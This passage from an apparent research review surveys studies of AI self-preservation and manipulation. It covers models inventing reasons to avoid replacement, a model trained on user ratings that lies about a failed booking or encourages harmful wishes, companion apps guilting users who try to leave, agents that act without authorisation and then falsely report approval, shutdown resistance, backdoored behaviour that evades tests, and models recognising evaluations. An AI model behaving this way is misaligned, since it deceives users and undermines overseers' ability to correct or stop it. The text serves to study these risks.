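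*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which is mainly about a method of prompting models to reason about ethics, reports a replication with later models. They clearly refused to take part in a related scenario about corporate espionage. In the blackmail scenario, they mostly refused or ran out of space while apparently refusing. But the scenarios had been public since 2025, so the models may have learned to recognise them. The paper recommends harder, less public scenarios.

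### Slanted advice

A model can also steer people by giving biased advice. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models from 2024 and 2025 whether an organisation should replace its AI system with a newer one. Each model considered 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The benchmark scores were the same both times, and the replacement was always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points.

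The researchers counted how often a model recommended both keeping the old system when the model was the old system and switching when the model was the new one. They call this the self-preservation rate. A model that judged only by the scores would have a rate of zero. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40 percent, including GPT-5.2 at 61.3 percent and a version of Grok 4 at 77.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 3.5 percent.

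A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25 percent, but it would also vote against itself in both roles 25 percent of the time. Migliarini and colleagues found that models almost never did this, so the high rates aren't just noise. Models playing the old system invented drawbacks of switching that the scenario didn't mention, then dismissed the same drawbacks when playing the new system. The bias was strongest when the scores differed by less than 2 points, where either recommendation could seem reasonable.

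The models also judged as outsiders with no role. These verdicts consistently agreed with the ones they gave as the replacement, but for the models with the highest rates, they agreed much less with the ones given as the system in use. This suggests that the distortion comes mainly from the system facing replacement. The distortion persisted when the system in use was a known security risk, with rates between 31 and 78 percent for the six models tested.

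Explicit instructions reduced the bias but didn't always remove it. When the researchers told Qwen3-30B to accept replacement, the rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 percent in the standard version and from 33.2 to 3.2 percent in the reasoning version. Longer reasoning generally reduced the bias too, but it may also have helped models recognise the test. The reasoning version's rate fell to 19.7 percent when the prompt merely said it was an evaluation.

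A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement either. In another test with real model names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger at least half the time, including some with lower scores.

The design comes close to isolating steering, because the facts stay the same while the model's stake changes. But telling a model "you are the current system" may also prompt it to play the role of that system's advocate. The neutral comparison partly addresses this concern, since the models argued less one-sidedly as the replacement, but it can't rule out that they were playing a threatened system that would be expected to defend itself. The test also measures only the advice, since no person reads it and makes a decision.

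### Learning to steer from users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training could teach a model to steer people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

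The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to divert users from booking instead. Here the user's request creates the obligation. The model can't fulfil the request, but if the user withdraws it, the model avoids the bad rating without disobeying her.

In another setting, simulated users discussed personal problems with the model, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful wishes. Even when only 2 percent of users did this, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions, encourage them, and behave properly with everyone else. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. In this setting, mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion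 parameters also learned harmful behaviour from user ratings.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real ratings would have this effect. But it does show that an initially well-behaved model can learn to steer users if this improves its score, without anyone telling it to or threatening to shut it down.

Commercial chatbots can also influence people's decisions to stop talking to them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how six companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. In 37 percent of their replies, the apps used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of these conversations, but the researchers also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults.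 Manipulative replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the tactics made them more likely to say they would leave the app for good.

Saying goodbye is much like asking an agent to stop, and these replies influence whether people end the conversation in ordinary use. The audit doesn't show why the apps behave this way. Developers may have instructed the chatbots to keep people talking, or the chatbots may have learned to do so from ratings or human dialogue. Most of the companies earn more when people stay longer, so the motive may be the company's.

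*The Agent Knew* (2026) describes agents that exceed their authority and then ask for permission as though they hadn't yet acted. If the person refuses, they report that they couldn't do the task because they lacked permission, although they have already done it. These agents conceal that the decision came too late rather than trying to influence it, so the person still believes that her refusal had an effect. The paper also cites evidence from real coding work, in which agents merged code without authorisation and falsely claimed that somebody had approved it.

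### The sceptical reading

Thorstad doesn't expect sceptics to deny that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations, or that future ones probably will unless developers intervene. He doubts that we can learn much from the evidence about whether an AI system would refuse to stop when it was about to cause a catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues used a single maths task in which nothing harmful was at stake, and the models had no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt their work. Once the models had instructions to allow shutdown, Grok 4 accounted for most of the remaining resistance, and Thorstad thinks that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He adds that Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the models they tested.

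The 2026 results on obedience mostly support him. When the models in *ShutdownMod* could verify the request, four of the seven had a failure-to-stop rate of at most 1.1 percent in every setting. But even those four were less reliable on some tasks when they could not verify it, and none of these tests involved a catastrophe either.

In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader argued that their explanation is itself worrying. The reader's reasoning was that shutdown interferes with almost any task, so a model that works this out for each new task will keep resisting, even without a lasting desire to survive. Explicit instructions can prevent one form of resistance at a time, the reader added, but nobody can list every form in advance. One of the researchers replied that the worst dangers become much more manageable if people can set a model's goals in plain words and impose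 limits that override them. He was more worried about goals that a model carries from one task to the next.

Both sides accept the experimental results but disagree about what would happen outside the test. When a human's choice triggers the obligation, the commenter's worry seems stronger. The researchers got the behaviour they wanted by explicitly instructing the model to let a shutdown happen. A model could follow that instruction perfectly and still write a report so reassuring that nobody orders a shutdown.

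A simplified case shows how much Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 theorem depends on the assumption that Thorstad rejects, that all the reward functions that fit the training data are equally likely. Suppose an agent in an unfamiliar situation can settle in any of n + 1 states, one of which is shutdown. It cares enough about the future to choose whichever has the highest reward. If training says nothing about these states, and the highest reward is equally likely to belong to any of them, then

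P(the agent prefers shutdown) = 1 / (n + 1).

The probability is 10 percent with nine alternatives and 1 percent with 99. The obedience results support Thorstad's side. Agents in the middle of a programming task have many ways to continue, yet most usually stop when asked. But they may have seen similar requests in training, which would make these tests more familiar than the situations in the theorem.

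Krakovna and Kramar could reply that their theorem covers only cases where training leaves the rewards undetermined. Thorstad notes that they don't argue that such situations are common or would lead to catastrophe. He also accepts that current training may give models too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks. Fable 5's failure rate on the same benchmark rose from 0 to 23 percent when it could no longer verify the request, so a model that obeys in one setting may not obey in a slightly different one.

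Good test results can also be misleading. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to argue against its own shutdown only when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers. They tried ten ways of drawing out the behaviour, with 100 answers for each, and couldn't distinguish this model from one without the hidden tendency. They could distinguish the two after briefly training 5 percent of each model's parameters on open examples of the behaviour, because the model with the hidden tendency picked it up faster. Since the researchers had put the tendency there, the study is evidence that ordinary tests can miss hidden behaviour, but it doesn't show what released models hide.

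Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *ShutdownMod*, two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average scores were about 0.95 and 0.98 for the benchmark tests, but only 0.79 for the tests built from recorded developer sessions, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The low failure rates in the session-based tests are therefore harder to attribute to models recognising a test.

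### Isolating a motive to steer

Researchers could run the earlier test of intent, which makes the operator's answer irrelevant to the agent, on trained models. They could give a model a task, let it discover a fault in its own work, and have it report the fault to an operator who can stop the model. In half the runs, they would truthfully tell the model that the operator's decision would have no effect. They would also need runs in which the model reports on a different system, to check whether it describes any fault less fully when somebody might act on it.

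Suppose the model mentioned the fault in this share of its reports (the figures are invented):

| Subject of the report | Operator can stop the work | Operator's decision has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own work | 70% | 90% |
| Another system's work | 86% | 90% |

The model mentions the fault in its own work 20 percentage points less often when the operator can stop the work than when the operator can't. When the work isn't its own, the drop is 4 points. The 16-point difference is the effect of the model's own stake. If the model were merely careless, it would leave out the fault about equally often in all four cases.

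The researchers could then reverse the incentive by giving the model a task that it completes better if the operator stops it early. A model that influences the operator to serve its task should then exaggerate faults, while one that imitates a threatened machine might still play them down. The researchers should also repeat the experiment without an assigned task, as Lynch and colleagues did, and again with an explicit instruction to leave the decision to the operator. If the difference disappears without a task, it probably came from trying to finish the work. If it disappears only with the instruction, the model can refrain from influencing the decision but doesn't do so by default.

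In their prompts, Cullen and colleagues varied whether influencing an overseer would reduce a model's score. A similar variation here would show how much a model will give up to avoid being stopped.

The model's reports should go to real people, who would decide whether to stop the work. Researchers could then compare how often these readers stop faulty work and how often they stop sound work, since an omission matters little if readers notice the fault anyway. Researchers could also send a genuine stop request at the end of every run. If a model always obeyed that request, but its earlier reports had made people less likely to stop faulty work, it would be influencing their choice without disobeying anyone.
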